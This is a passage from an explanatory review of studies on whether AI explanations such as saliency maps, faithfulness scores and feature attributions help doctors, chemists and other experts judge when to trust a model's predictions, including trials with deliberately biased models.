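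Han and colleagues asked 22 doctors and 22 computer science students to imagine that an organisation had hired them to decide which image-classifying models to recommend. One task was to distinguish lobar pneumonia, which shows as a white area on an X-ray, from pneumothorax, which shows as a dark one. Participants first classified each image themselves, then saw an explanation of the model's answer and chose one of five responses, from "reject the model" (−2) to "recommend the model" (2). The researchers told them that each image involved a different model and that every model was 97% accurate.

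Each explanation consisted of a saliency map and an "F-score", a measure of faithfulness from 0 to 1. An F-score is normally calculated by using the explanation as a simple model and counting how often its output roughly matches the real model's on slightly altered copies of the image. The researchers invented both parts for this experiment. They drew the maps in an illustration program to highlight either a clearly relevant or a clearly irrelevant region, and assigned extreme F-scores, such as 0.95 or 0.05. Each task had one image for each of the four combinations of map and score.

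Two butterfly tasks served as controls. One was to tell male monarch butterflies from females. The researchers taught the students, but not the doctors, which wing markings to look for, so the students became the experts. The other was to tell monarchs from viceroys, a similar species, and the researchers taught both groups how to do it.

The table shows how much the average trust score rose when the map was aligned instead of misaligned, and when the F-score was high instead of low.

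| Task and group | Effect of alignment, high F-score | Effect of alignment, low F-score | Effect of high F-score, aligned map | Effect of high F-score, misaligned map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, doctors | 1.81 | 1.11 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| X-rays, students | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Butterfly sex, students (taught) | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Butterfly sex, doctors (not taught) | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
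| Butterfly species, both groups (taught) | 1.25 and 1.63 | 0.95 and 1.47 | 0.05 and 0.30 | −0.11 and 0.00 |

Among people who knew the subject, all the effects of alignment were statistically significant and none of the effects of faithfulness were. One doctor reported checking "whether the model looked at the relevant anatomy". After learning a few facts about wing markings, the students responded much as the doctors did, so the effect doesn't depend on years of professional training, and having something to compare the map with seems to be enough.

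### What the answers should have looked like

Under Bayes' rule, an unfaithful map should barely change an expert's confidence. In the earlier example of the chemist, if the maps reflected the model in only 5% of cases, the difference in confidence between seeing an aligned map and a misaligned one would be about a fifteenth as large as if they reflected it in 95%. The doctors discounted unfaithful maps far too little, since the effect of alignment was still 61% as large when the F-score was low as when it was high.

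A misaligned map should also lower trust more when its F-score is high. If a map highlights the wrong part of an X-ray, the model probably uses that part when the map describes the model well, but the model may be fine when the map describes it badly. The doctors' trust should therefore have fallen when a misaligned map had a high F-score, but it rose by 0.11, and no other group's trust fell by more than 0.11. Participants may have read the F-score as a general mark of quality, if they used it at all, rather than as a guide to how seriously to take the map.

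That would also explain why the untaught doctors trusted some butterfly models more when the F-score was high. Han and colleagues say that laypeople correctly focus on faithfulness, but a high F-score shows only that the map describes the model. For someone who doesn't know which wing markings matter, that alone is no reason to recommend the model.

The evidence that laypeople respond to faithfulness is also weak. Only one of the four relevant results was significant, and the students' trust in the X-ray models barely responded to anything. The paper describes keeping only laypeople who classified all four images wrongly, which someone guessing would do once in 16 tries. But the averages for the X-ray task are consistent with including all 22 students, so the actual filter was probably looser.

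The significance threshold also contains an arithmetic error. Han and colleagues ran 36 tests, so they divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by 36. This gives about 0.0014, but they report 0.0001, even though they counted results with p-values as high as 0.00077 as significant. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if there is no real effect.) The doctors' response to alignment when the F-score was low had a p-value of about 0.00025, so it was significant under the correct threshold but not under the printed one. Their response to faithfulness when the map was aligned narrowly missed the correct threshold, with a p-value of 0.0026. The study therefore shows that alignment mattered a lot to doctors, but not that they ignored faithfulness.

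The groups were small, and each combination had only one image, so some of the differences may be due to the particular images. Real maps are seldom as clearly right or wrong as the invented ones. The doctors also had to judge a model from one prediction, using a measure they had just learned about. A research scientist would usually have more time and more examples.

### Chemists judging solubility

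Researchers who develop explanation methods sometimes ask experts only whether an explanation matches what they already know. *Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis* (2025) describes a test with chemists who had at least a master's degree. For each of 19 compounds, the chemists saw nine maps, some of them random, and chose the one that best highlighted the atoms that make the compound dissolve in water. The instructions told them to consider only plausibility. The map from the paper's own method was the most frequent choice for 14 of the compounds.

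The chemists were answering a question about the compound, so they could choose a map that got the chemistry right but misdescribed the model. The paper measured faithfulness separately, by masking atoms, and its method did well on most of those tests. The paper also treats the chemists' choices as confirmation that the explanations are useful in practice, but those choices don't show whether the maps would help a chemist notice a bad model.

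*DISSOLVR* (2026) measured chemists' trust directly. It describes a system in which a language model explains a solubility model's predictions, using SHAP scores and the solubility model's decision rules. Twenty-two chemists, seven of them professors, examined 15 predictions. Their own answers were right 17.9% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Reading the explanations raised their average trust rating from 3.58 to 3.75. Trust rose in 23.6% of cases, fell in 10.3% and did not change in the rest.

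The increase may have been justified, since the model predicts solubility well on standard tests. But chemists who could not predict the answer themselves had little basis for judging it except whether the reasons sounded like good chemistry. The process for writing the explanations requires interpretations consistent with chemical intuition, so they are likely to sound right even when the model is wrong. A later step checks the text against the model's data and may catch some errors. Even so, an explanation written to sound like chemistry is weaker evidence, for the same reason that the best of four maps is.

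### Data scientists who misread the tools

Data scientists know more than most doctors or chemists about how models work, but many also misread explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Some participants used SHAP, and others used a readable model like the one Caruana and colleagues built for pneumonia. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in predicted income at that age.

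Only four of the 11 noticed a problem with the spike. On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six problems the researchers had prepared, but rated their understanding of the graphs at 5.6 out of 7. One said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another compared average ages in the dataset, found that they agreed with SHAP, and concluded that nothing was wrong. This check used the same faulty data as the model, so it could not have exposed the fault.

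Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw explanations with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, as they should have been, but rated it about as ready for use as the others did. Only 5.6% of participants could accurately say what the scores meant in an explanation of a single prediction, and 1.9% could do so for the other graphs.

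One participant who saw the rearranged names attributed a prediction of high income to the person's education, full-time job and marriage, and said it made "actual sense". Another, who saw the real explanations, reasoned that widowed people earn more because they inherit. Someone who can find a reason for almost any explanation will judge a shortcut model's explanation to be aligned with what they know nearly as often as a sound model's, so their judgement provides almost no evidence about whether the model is sound.

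Experience helped, in that people who had used machine learning for longer tended to read the graphs more accurately and to rate the model as less ready. The analyses were exploratory, and the results may not carry over to a scientist reading a map of an unfamiliar protein, because everyone has some opinion about what affects income.

### Early errors and lasting distrust

Experts also compare a model's answers with their expectations. In *Trust in Prediction Models* (2021), Ooge and Verbert showed food-price forecasts to four professionals in farming and food, all experienced with predictive models. The model was a simple curve fitted to past prices and extended five years ahead. One professional distrusted the first forecast because it rose more steeply than expected, while another trusted it because prices usually rise. Two of the four trusted the model throughout and two did not, despite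 similar expertise. Four people are too few to show how common either response is, but the interviews show that agreement with expectations can raise trust even when the forecast has little support.

Knowledge of the subject clearly helps when it lets someone recognise a wrong answer. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, showed 111 people 40 pictures of insects and related animals, each with a saliency map and a name that supposedly came from an AI system. About half had studied entomology at university for at least a year, and the rest knew little about it. The names were right for only 19 of the 40 pictures. An entomologist had drawn every map to show the parts of the animal an expert would use, so the maps looked sensible even when the name was wrong. The novices trusted the system too much and overestimated its accuracy because they couldn't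 spot the errors.

The order of the pictures affected only the people with training. Some participants saw all the system's correct names first, others saw all the wrong ones first, and everyone rated their trust after every five pictures. Trained people who saw the correct names first started with high trust, which fell as errors appeared. Those who saw the errors first started with low trust, which rose only slightly when the system began getting everything right. Eleven of these 27 people said they had distrusted the system throughout, and five said their trust had fallen. One noticed the improvement but found the early mistakes "too scandalous" to forgive.

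Some of this difference is reasonable. Someone who has just seen 19 correct answers should trust the system more at that point than someone who has just seen 21 wrong ones, so the average of the eight ratings should depend on the order. The more telling result is that trained participants who had seen the correct names first gave higher final estimates of the system's overall accuracy, even though all of them had seen the same 40 pictures. A scientist who first tries a new model on a few difficult cases may likewise underrate it for a long time. Nourani and colleagues suggest starting with examples of both correct and incorrect outputs, so that a first impression doesn't depend on chance.

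### Do scientists prefer what is familiar?

Experts might reject a model simply because it is unfamiliar. *Experts' Familiarity Versus Optimality of Visualization Design* (2018) argues that scientists are often sceptical of new kinds of chart because familiar ones feel easier to read. Climate scientists, for example, still prefer rainbow colour scales despite plenty of evidence of their flaws, according to Dasgupta, Poco and colleagues in *The Effect of Color Scales on Climate Scientists' Objective and Subjective Performance*.

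Two experiments suggest that this preference is easy to overcome. In *Familiarity Vs Trust*, Dasgupta, Lee and colleagues (2017) gave 34 biologists six questions about data from ovarian cancer patients. Half used a new visual analysis tool and the rest used their usual tools, such as Excel or R. People with the new tool were more certain of their answers (3.43 against 2.98 on a scale from 1 to 5), and the difference came mainly from the questions that required interpretation. Years of experience had no significant effect.

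The study's researchers measured trust as participants' confidence in their own answers and did not test whether that confidence was excessive. They had also designed the new tool to inspire trust. One experienced biologist admired the tool's speed but wanted time to check that its statistical tests were appropriate before trusting it fully.

The second experiment did measure accuracy. In *Empirical Analysis of the Subjective Impressions and Objective Measures* (2017), Dasgupta, Burrows and colleagues asked 47 climate scientists to compare climate models using four kinds of chart. The slope plot, the least familiar of the four, joins each model's scores with a line so that similar models have similar shapes. On an accuracy scale where 1 is perfect, the scientists scored 0.860 with the slope plot and 0.806 with the Taylor plot, a standard chart in the field. A third of the scientists chose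 the slope plot as their overall favourite, only 4 percentage points fewer than chose the heat map.

Neither experiment involved a predictive model that could be wrong for hidden reasons, so they don't show how readily scientists would accept one. They do make it less likely that experts' distrust comes mainly from a dislike of anything new. A misaligned saliency map contradicts something a scientist believes, but a new chart can be unfamiliar without doing so.

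### Confirmation bias or the best available check

Confirmation bias is a tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. *What's the Difference?* (2026), drawing on a review by the psychologist Raymond Nickerson, describes it as largely unintentional and as affecting which information people look for, how they interpret ambiguous evidence and what they remember. The paper also cites a finding that AI advice made people more certain when it agreed with their first judgement. Agreement from an independent source is a good reason to be more certain, so this effect alone is not a bias.

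Han and colleagues suggest that a cognitive bias explains the doctors' answers in their study. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), which studied software that predicts where crime will happen, similarly reports that participants often fell into confirmation bias and that no form of explanation produced appropriate trust. But only 12 of its 192 participants were police officers, so it is mostly evidence about laypeople.

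The more charitable reading is that experts use the one check they can make. A doctor can't scramble a model's weights but does know where pneumonia appears on an X-ray. If most maps are reasonably faithful, checking them against expert knowledge is a good way to find bad models, as it was for COVID-19. The doctors in Han and colleagues' study also seemed aware of this check's limits. Asked whether they preferred accurate or interpretable models in medicine, 12 of 21 said it depends, noting that accuracy matters more in some situations, especially where medical knowledge is limited.

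This reading doesn't fully excuse the doctors' answers, because the researchers had already checked faithfulness and given them the result. The F-score affected the doctors' trust in the butterfly task, so they didn't simply overlook it. They may have misunderstood it, and the study can't separate misunderstanding from bias. Checking alignment was sensible, but giving so much weight to maps with an F-score of 0.05 was not, whatever the cause. Research scientists who have the model on their own computers have less excuse, because they can test faithfulness themselves.

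Better training in what the F-score means would help distinguish the two readings. Researchers could let experts practise on models with known faults, so that they see how often a map with a low F-score misleads, and then repeat the X-ray task. If the doctors had relied on alignment because it was the check they understood, alignment should now hardly matter when the F-score is low, and a high F-score should lower their trust in a model with a misaligned map. If they are biased towards maps that agree with them, alignment should matter about as much as before.

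Researchers could also show people a map without an F-score and offer them one free test of its faithfulness. A careful expert who is about to recommend a model because its map looks right has good reason to accept, since a failed test would show that the map is no basis for recommending the model. Someone with confirmation bias would mostly test the maps that look wrong.

A third experiment could give experts feedback on a series of models in which aligned maps are as common among the failures as among the successes. Experts who use alignment as evidence should gradually stop relying on it for models of that kind, while those who simply like to see their beliefs confirmed would keep relying on it.

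The experiment most relevant to research would compare how much a misaligned map lowers scientists' trust on settled and unsettled questions in their field. It should lower trust less on unsettled questions, as in the chemist's poorly understood field. If it lowers trust just as much, scientists will tend to reject the models that have found something new.

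## Experiments on whether explanations improve experts' reliance

An expert may like an explanation without making better decisions with it. Researchers therefore show experts a model's outputs with and without explanations and compare their decisions. Most of these trials recruited clinicians, and almost all concern confidence in a single prediction, not in how a model will behave on new data or in a claim about nature.

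### Measuring reliance

Suppose a laboratory asks two similar groups of experts to classify 100 tissue samples as diseased or healthy. Both groups see a model's answers, but only one sees explanations. The model is right on 80 samples and wrong on 20. The experts' responses below are invented.

| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 60 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
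| Agreement with the model | 68% | 86% |
| Under-reliance (right outputs rejected) | 20 ÷ 80 = 25% | 8 ÷ 80 = 10% |
| Over-reliance (wrong outputs accepted) | 8 ÷ 20 = 40% | 14 ÷ 20 = 70% |
| Correct final answers | 60 + 12 = 72% | 72 + 6 = 78% |

The explanations raise agreement by 18 percentage points and accuracy by 6, but the experts now miss 14 of the model's errors instead of 8, because they have become more willing to accept any output, right or wrong. A better measure of calibration is the gap between how often they accept right outputs and how often they accept wrong ones. Without explanations, they accept 75% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones, a gap of 35 points. With explanations, they accept 90% and 70%, a gap of 20 points, so they have become worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

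An expert who accepted every model output would be right 80% of the time, more often than either group. Neither group therefore reaches complementary performance, in which a person and a model together do better than either alone.

The gain in accuracy also depends on how often the model is right. Suppose the laboratory moves to a new kind of tissue, on which the model is right only half the time, and the experts still accept right and wrong outputs at the same rates as before. Their accuracy is 67.5% without explanations and 60% with them. At these acceptance rates, explanations help only if the model is right more than two-thirds of the time. Researchers who run a trial on familiar data may therefore recommend explanations that would lower experts' accuracy after a distribution shift.

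Some trials cannot detect over-reliance. Gaube and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave doctors only correct advice, with or without marks on the X-ray showing where the problem was. A review by Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, reports that among 223 doctors, the marks made those from outside radiology more accurate but had no significant effect on radiologists. Because the advice was never wrong, the trial could not test whether the marks would also have made doctors accept more errors.

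Trust ratings can even move in the opposite direction from accuracy. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that clinicians trusted the Centor score, a standard checklist for strep throat, more than an AI system that listed how much each input contributed. Because the comparison was with the checklist rather than with the same AI without explanations, the lower trust may have been a response to the AI itself. A researcher who had measured only trust would have concluded that the AI system was worse than the checklist.

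### Deliberately biased models

The largest of these trials, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a bad model. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

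Participants judged two patients without AI and six with it. A standard model made the predictions for three of those six, and a model that the researchers had deliberately biased made them for the other three. The researchers randomly chose about half the participants to see a saliency map, or heatmap, with each prediction.

One of the biased models assigned a high chance of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the model's heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Heatmaps that highlight the wrong features like this should lower an expert's confidence in a model.

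| | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no heatmap | +2.9 points | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model, heatmap | +4.4 points | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model, no heatmap | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model, heatmap | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy far more than the standard model raised it, and the heatmaps did not clearly help. With a biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, but the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points. The heatmaps might therefore have lowered accuracy slightly or recovered well over half of the accuracy lost to the biased models, though the trial rules out a full recovery.

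Taken at face value, the figures also suggest that without heatmaps, the losses would outweigh the gains for clinicians if more than about 20% of the predictions were biased. With heatmaps, the threshold would be about 33%. Both thresholds depend on differences between groups that could be due to chance.

Clinicians had to work out that a bright area over the bones meant the model was using age, and then that age was the wrong reason for its prediction. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that people need to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. Each clinician also saw only three biased predictions, which gave them little chance to notice a pattern. A research scientist who could look through hundreds of heatmaps from one model would have a better chance, as the COVID-19 researchers did when they found that their models were using letters on X-rays.

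### Prescribing without an agreed answer

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) studied prescriptions for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Doctors disagree about how to treat sepsis, so there is no agreed correct answer to score their prescriptions against. In the experiment, 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed fluid and a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) for each of 16 patients described on a screen. For some patients the doctors had no extra information. For others they saw the doses that other doctors had prescribed, the doses an AI system recommended, or the AI's doses along with the inputs that had most influenced them.

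The AI's recommendation shifted the average fluid dose by 90 ml an hour from the dose given by doctors with no extra information, and by 85 ml an hour when it came with an explanation. The vasopressor dose shifted by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without an explanation. Because Nagendran and colleagues counted a change in either direction as positive, some of these shifts may reflect ordinary disagreement between doctors. Showing doctors what other doctors had prescribed was associated with a shift of 70 ml an hour in the fluid dose, which was not statistically significant. Comparing the AI with and without an explanation is more informative, and shows almost no difference.

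Doctors' opinions of the explanations did not predict how much they relied on the AI. Doctors still in training rated the explanations' usefulness at 2.22 out of 5 and senior doctors at 1.97, but a doctor's rating did not correlate with how closely that doctor followed the explained recommendations. Doctors with a favourable attitude to AI did not follow it more closely either.

The explanations may have had little effect because the recommendation had already persuaded every doctor who was open to it. The explanations were also very simple, and several doctors said the inputs listed in them made no physiological sense. Doctors took about 80 seconds per patient with or without an explanation, so they can't have studied the explanations for long. Since nobody knows the right doses, the experiment measures how much the AI influenced doctors but not whether they relied on it too much or too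 little.

### More trust without better diagnoses

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) designed explanations to suit dermatologists. Fourteen dermatologists annotated 3,611 images of melanomas (a dangerous skin cancer) and harmless moles, marking the features that supported each diagnosis. The researchers trained a model to recognise the same features. Its explanations use dermatologists' terms to name the features it finds, and outline them on the image.

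A group of 116 clinicians diagnosed images in three phases: alone, then with the model's answers, and finally with its answers and explanations. Accuracy in the table is the average of the rates of correct diagnosis for melanomas and for moles.

| | Alone | With AI | With AI and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the model | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the model was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

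The explanations raised trust in the model by 17.5% and clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%, but the gain in accuracy from 72.3% to 73.2% could easily be due to chance. Agreement rose slightly overall. Over-reliance rose by 4.8 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 10.9, so it is unclear whether the explanations made clinicians accept more errors. The explained phase always came last, so some of the extra trust may reflect growing familiarity with the system.

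In the last phase, clinicians could see whether the model was confident in its answer, which allowed a direct test of calibration. They should have trusted it less when it was unsure, but average trust was almost the same for confident predictions (6.95) and uncertain ones (6.96). Agreement did affect trust, which averaged 7.55 when the clinician's diagnosis matched the model's and 4.80 when it did not. Trust also rose slightly when the features the model listed overlapped with those the clinician had chosen (correlation 0.087), as one would expect given that experts judge explanations by what they already know.

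The clinicians relied on the model both too much and too little. They accepted about two-thirds of its wrong answers, but their accuracy with its help was only 73.2%, while the model alone scored 81% on its own test images. If the two sets of images were about equally hard, the clinicians would have done better by accepting every answer, and better still by learning which ones to reject.

A later experiment with a similar system did find a benefit. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images while a device tracked their eyes. They were 2.8 percentage points more accurate with explanations than with the AI's answers alone, a statistically significant difference. They also looked at more places in the images when they disagreed with the system, which suggests that disagreement made them look more closely. A true benefit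 of one or two percentage points could easily have produced the results of both experiments.

### Which kind of explanation experts see

The form of an explanation can matter more than whether there is one. In 2022, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system that was right in six cases and wrong in two. Some saw boxes around the areas that supposedly supported the advice, while the others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested illness for comparison.

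When the advice was right, physicians' accuracy was 92.8% with boxes and 85.3% with comparison images. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians shown boxes also settled on the AI's answer sooner, whether or not it was right, although they did not rate the advice as clearly more useful. At these accuracy rates, boxes give better results unless the model is wrong more than about three-quarters of the time, but probably by making physicians accept advice more readily, not by helping them spot errors. The trial had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether either kind was better than no explanation. Radiologists made the explanations by hand, so the trial also did not test whether explanations were faithful to a model.

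In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024) varied how much explanation radiologists saw. Six radiologists judged whether small growths in the lung were cancerous, using a model that first scores visible attributes, such as roundness and sharpness of the edge, and bases its answer on those scores. In a third of the 36 cases, the radiologists saw only the model's answer. In another third they also saw the attribute scores, and in the rest they saw both of these and prototypes, which are example images that illustrate each attribute. The model was wrong in half the cases in each third.

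When the model was right, radiologists were most accurate with the full explanation. When it was wrong, the full explanation made them less accurate, while the scores alone made little difference. They also tended to be more confident in wrong answers when they were given more explanation. Yet five of the six said the scores helped them judge whether a growth was cancerous.

This result is only suggestive, with six people and 12 growths for each version. The radiologists also worked from single flat images instead of the scans they normally scroll through, which may have made them easier to sway. But this model bases its answer on the attributes it displays, so its explanations were more likely to be faithful than most post-hoc maps, and they still made its wrong answers more convincing.

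Written explanations can also improve or worsen reliance, depending on their format. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) studied explanations from language models in radiology. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a summary in a trade publication, step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses and more appropriate reliance. A differential diagnosis, which lists the illnesses that might explain the findings, increased the risk that doctors would follow wrong suggestions, even though doctors use that format themselves.

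### When the mere presence of an explanation persuades

Several experiments suggest that people respond to the presence of an explanation as well as its content. Nagendran and colleagues describe one in which people moved further towards an AI's answer when it came with an explanation, but good explanations moved them no further than poor ones. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites another in which people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as real ones. Similarly, random heatmaps in the hotel-review experiment produced most of the improvement that real heatmaps did.

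A system's ability to give reasons may be weak evidence that competent people built it, as a well-designed interface may be. But the presence of an explanation isn't evidence that a particular output is right, because the software attaches one to every output, right or wrong. Someone who becomes more confident in each answer because it has an explanation will accept more right answers and more wrong ones.

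Gallée and colleagues describe a study in which Bansal and colleagues gave people highlighted words for a text classification task and handwritten justifications for a question-answering task. These explanations made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Afroogh and colleagues cite a similar result for language models, whose explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Rosenbacke and colleagues review a study of chemotherapy prescribing in which 41 practitioners were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations.

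The effect has limits. In a study by Papenmeier and colleagues, also summarised by Gallée and colleagues, people identified offensive texts with the help of a model. Participants trusted a more accurate model more, but highlighting the words behind its answers did not increase their trust, and nonsensical highlights could reduce it. People can easily tell that a highlighted word such as "the" does not make a sentence offensive. A placebo explanation probably works best where users cannot judge the reasons themselves, as is often the case when a scientist uses a model to predict something unfamiliar.

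Experts also sometimes ignore explanations or use them in ways that would not help them catch an error. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe interviews with 16 physicians and pharmacists, some of whom ignored explanations that were long, seemed redundant or would delay a decision. Others used them only to confirm what they already thought.

Experts often accept wrong advice from a model. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. In another study they cite, on psychiatric medication, explanations did not prevent clinicians from being misled by deliberately poor recommendations. An explanation therefore has to overcome a strong tendency to accept a model's advice, and one that mainly makes the system look competent will strengthen that tendency.

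### Telling people about limits and uncertainty

Developers could also tell users directly when to be careful. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this, with preregistered hypotheses, on 418 UK adults who were not medical experts. Each participant rated 15 AI assessments of skin marks, all shown with the same three items: a melanoma score, a score for how familiar this kind of image was to the model, and a saliency map. Only the introduction varied. Some participants saw no examples, others saw high-confidence predictions, low-confidence predictions or both, and one group also learned that slightly rotating or blurring an image could change the AI's answer.

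The examples made little difference. Learning about the model's limits affected how well ratings of individual predictions matched the model's real performance, but only on some measures and only compared with the group that saw no examples. Participants did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. Everyone saw the same display, so the experiment tests the effect of warnings and examples, not whether the explanations themselves helped.

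Ventura and colleagues emphasise that the set of cases people saw mattered far more than the introduction. Each participant received one of five sets, and the model was right more often on some sets than on others. The set accounted for 31% of the variation in how far people's trust was from the model's performance, while the introduction added about 3%. They conclude that people noticed differences in the model's quality, but some of the 31% would appear even if nobody had. If everyone rated their trust at 70%, people who saw the model get 70% of cases right would look perfectly calibrated, and people who saw it get 50% right would look overconfident. The set explained only 6.4% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, which is better evidence of how much people noticed.

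Participants also gave almost the same answers when asked how much they trusted a prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate it was, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.93 between the ratings. A trust questionnaire may therefore measure little more than whether people think the model is right.

*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for explaining a model's uncertainty instead of its prediction. The method calculates how uncertain a prediction is and how much each part of the input contributes to that uncertainty. In one example, a model wrongly predicted lung cancer, and the method attributed much of the uncertainty to the input "smoker". An oncologist pointed out that a yes-or-no answer about smoking was not enough and that doctors would need to know how much the patient smoked.

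Five medical experts then examined nine predictions about blood cells. They first saw each prediction with its uncertainty score and rated how much they agreed with it. Six of the nine predictions were wrong, and the experts agreed with them in 12 of 30 responses. They had not yet seen any explanation, so this 40% over-reliance shows the weakness of an uncertainty score on its own. The experts then saw which parts of the image the model was uncertain about and reported whether their confidence in the prediction had changed.

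| Three predictions of each kind | Effect of the explanation on confidence |
|---|---|
| Right, low uncertainty | Tended to rise, as it should |
| Wrong, high uncertainty | Tended to fall, as it should |
| Wrong, low uncertainty | Mixed, with four of 15 responses reporting a rise |

In the first two rows, the uncertainty score already pointed to the correct response, so anything that made experts take it more seriously would have improved their calibration. The third row is the harder test, because the model was wrong and its uncertainty score gave no sign of it. All four expert responses that reported a rise gave the same reason, that the model seemed unsure about the same things as they were. They treated agreement as a sign of competence, even though the prediction was wrong. Wang and colleagues present the study as evidence of better calibrated trust, which is reasonable for the first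 two rows, but five people and nine images are too few to support a firm conclusion.

### Can explanations calibrate trust at all?

Afroogh and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations have failed as a way to build users' trust. They contend that an explanation faithful to a complex model is too complicated for users, while a simple one misrepresents the model, so neither can give people well-founded trust. They recommend that communities of experts test and certify models instead, and note that doctors have safely used acetaminophen (paracetamol) for decades without fully understanding how it works. They accept that explanations can help developers look for faults.

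They cite the trial by Jabbour and colleagues selectively, reporting that a biased model with explanations lowered accuracy by 9.1 points but not that the same kind of model without explanations lowered it by 11.3. The trial is good evidence that heatmaps don't solve the problem of biased models, but it provides no evidence that heatmaps make the problem worse.

Four of the trials with experts compared the experts' accuracy when they used the same AI with and without explanations. All four results slightly favour explanations.

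| Participants | Gain in accuracy from adding explanations |
|---|---|
| 457 hospital clinicians, standard model | 1.5 points |
| The same clinicians, biased model | 2.3 points (not significant) |
| 116 clinicians diagnosing skin images | 0.9 points (not significant) |
| 76 dermatologists in the eye-tracking study | 2.8 points (significant) |
| 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans | 0.8 points (not significant) |

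*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a review, reports that the neurosurgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw saliency maps. Like the 116 skin clinicians, the neurosurgeons always saw the explanations last, so practice may account for some of the difference.

A small benefit is therefore more plausible than none, but it may not come from better calibration. In the invented example, accuracy rose because experts accepted more answers from a model that was usually right. The skin clinicians' higher agreement with the model fits that account. The 2.3-point gain with the biased model fits it less well, because accepting more of that model's answers should have made clinicians less accurate. If the gain is real, some clinicians used the heatmaps to reject bad advice.

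Interviews with radiologists illustrate how that can happen. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) compares types of explanation for a system that assesses how far a cancer has spread. One type let radiologists check individual lesions against the scan. Their confidence rose when the explanation matched what they saw and fell when it exposed an error. But they most trusted another type, which resembled clinical reasoning. A trial that measures only trust will favour explanations that sound like an expert over those that let users check the answer.

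Reviews cannot yet settle whether explanations improve experts' reliance on models. Rosenbacke and colleagues screened 778 articles and found only ten that measured how explanations affect practising clinicians' trust. Trust rose in five, did not change in three, and rose or fell with the kind of explanation in two. The reviewers judged the risk of bias to be at least moderate in all ten. Their count gives a study of two physicians the same weight as one of 295, and the larger study measured physicians' willingness to use AI they found explainable, not the decisions they had made with it. More basically, a rise in trust is good only if it is warranted, so the five studies in which trust rose do not by themselves show that explanations improved reliance.

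The 2026 review of medical imaging rated only eight studies, 15.7% of those it covered, as having a low risk of bias. One of the strongest had 118 participants, but they were not medical experts. Another surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated saliency maps highly for trust and clarity, but it did not test experimentally whether the maps improved their decisions.

Adding a heatmap or a list of important inputs to each output has not reliably helped experts reject wrong outputs, and developers should not count such explanations as a safeguard against them. This evidence does not show that explanations *cannot* calibrate trust, because most of the trials tested these kinds of explanation, usually on people who were new to the system and saw only a few cases.

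### From clinicians to research scientists

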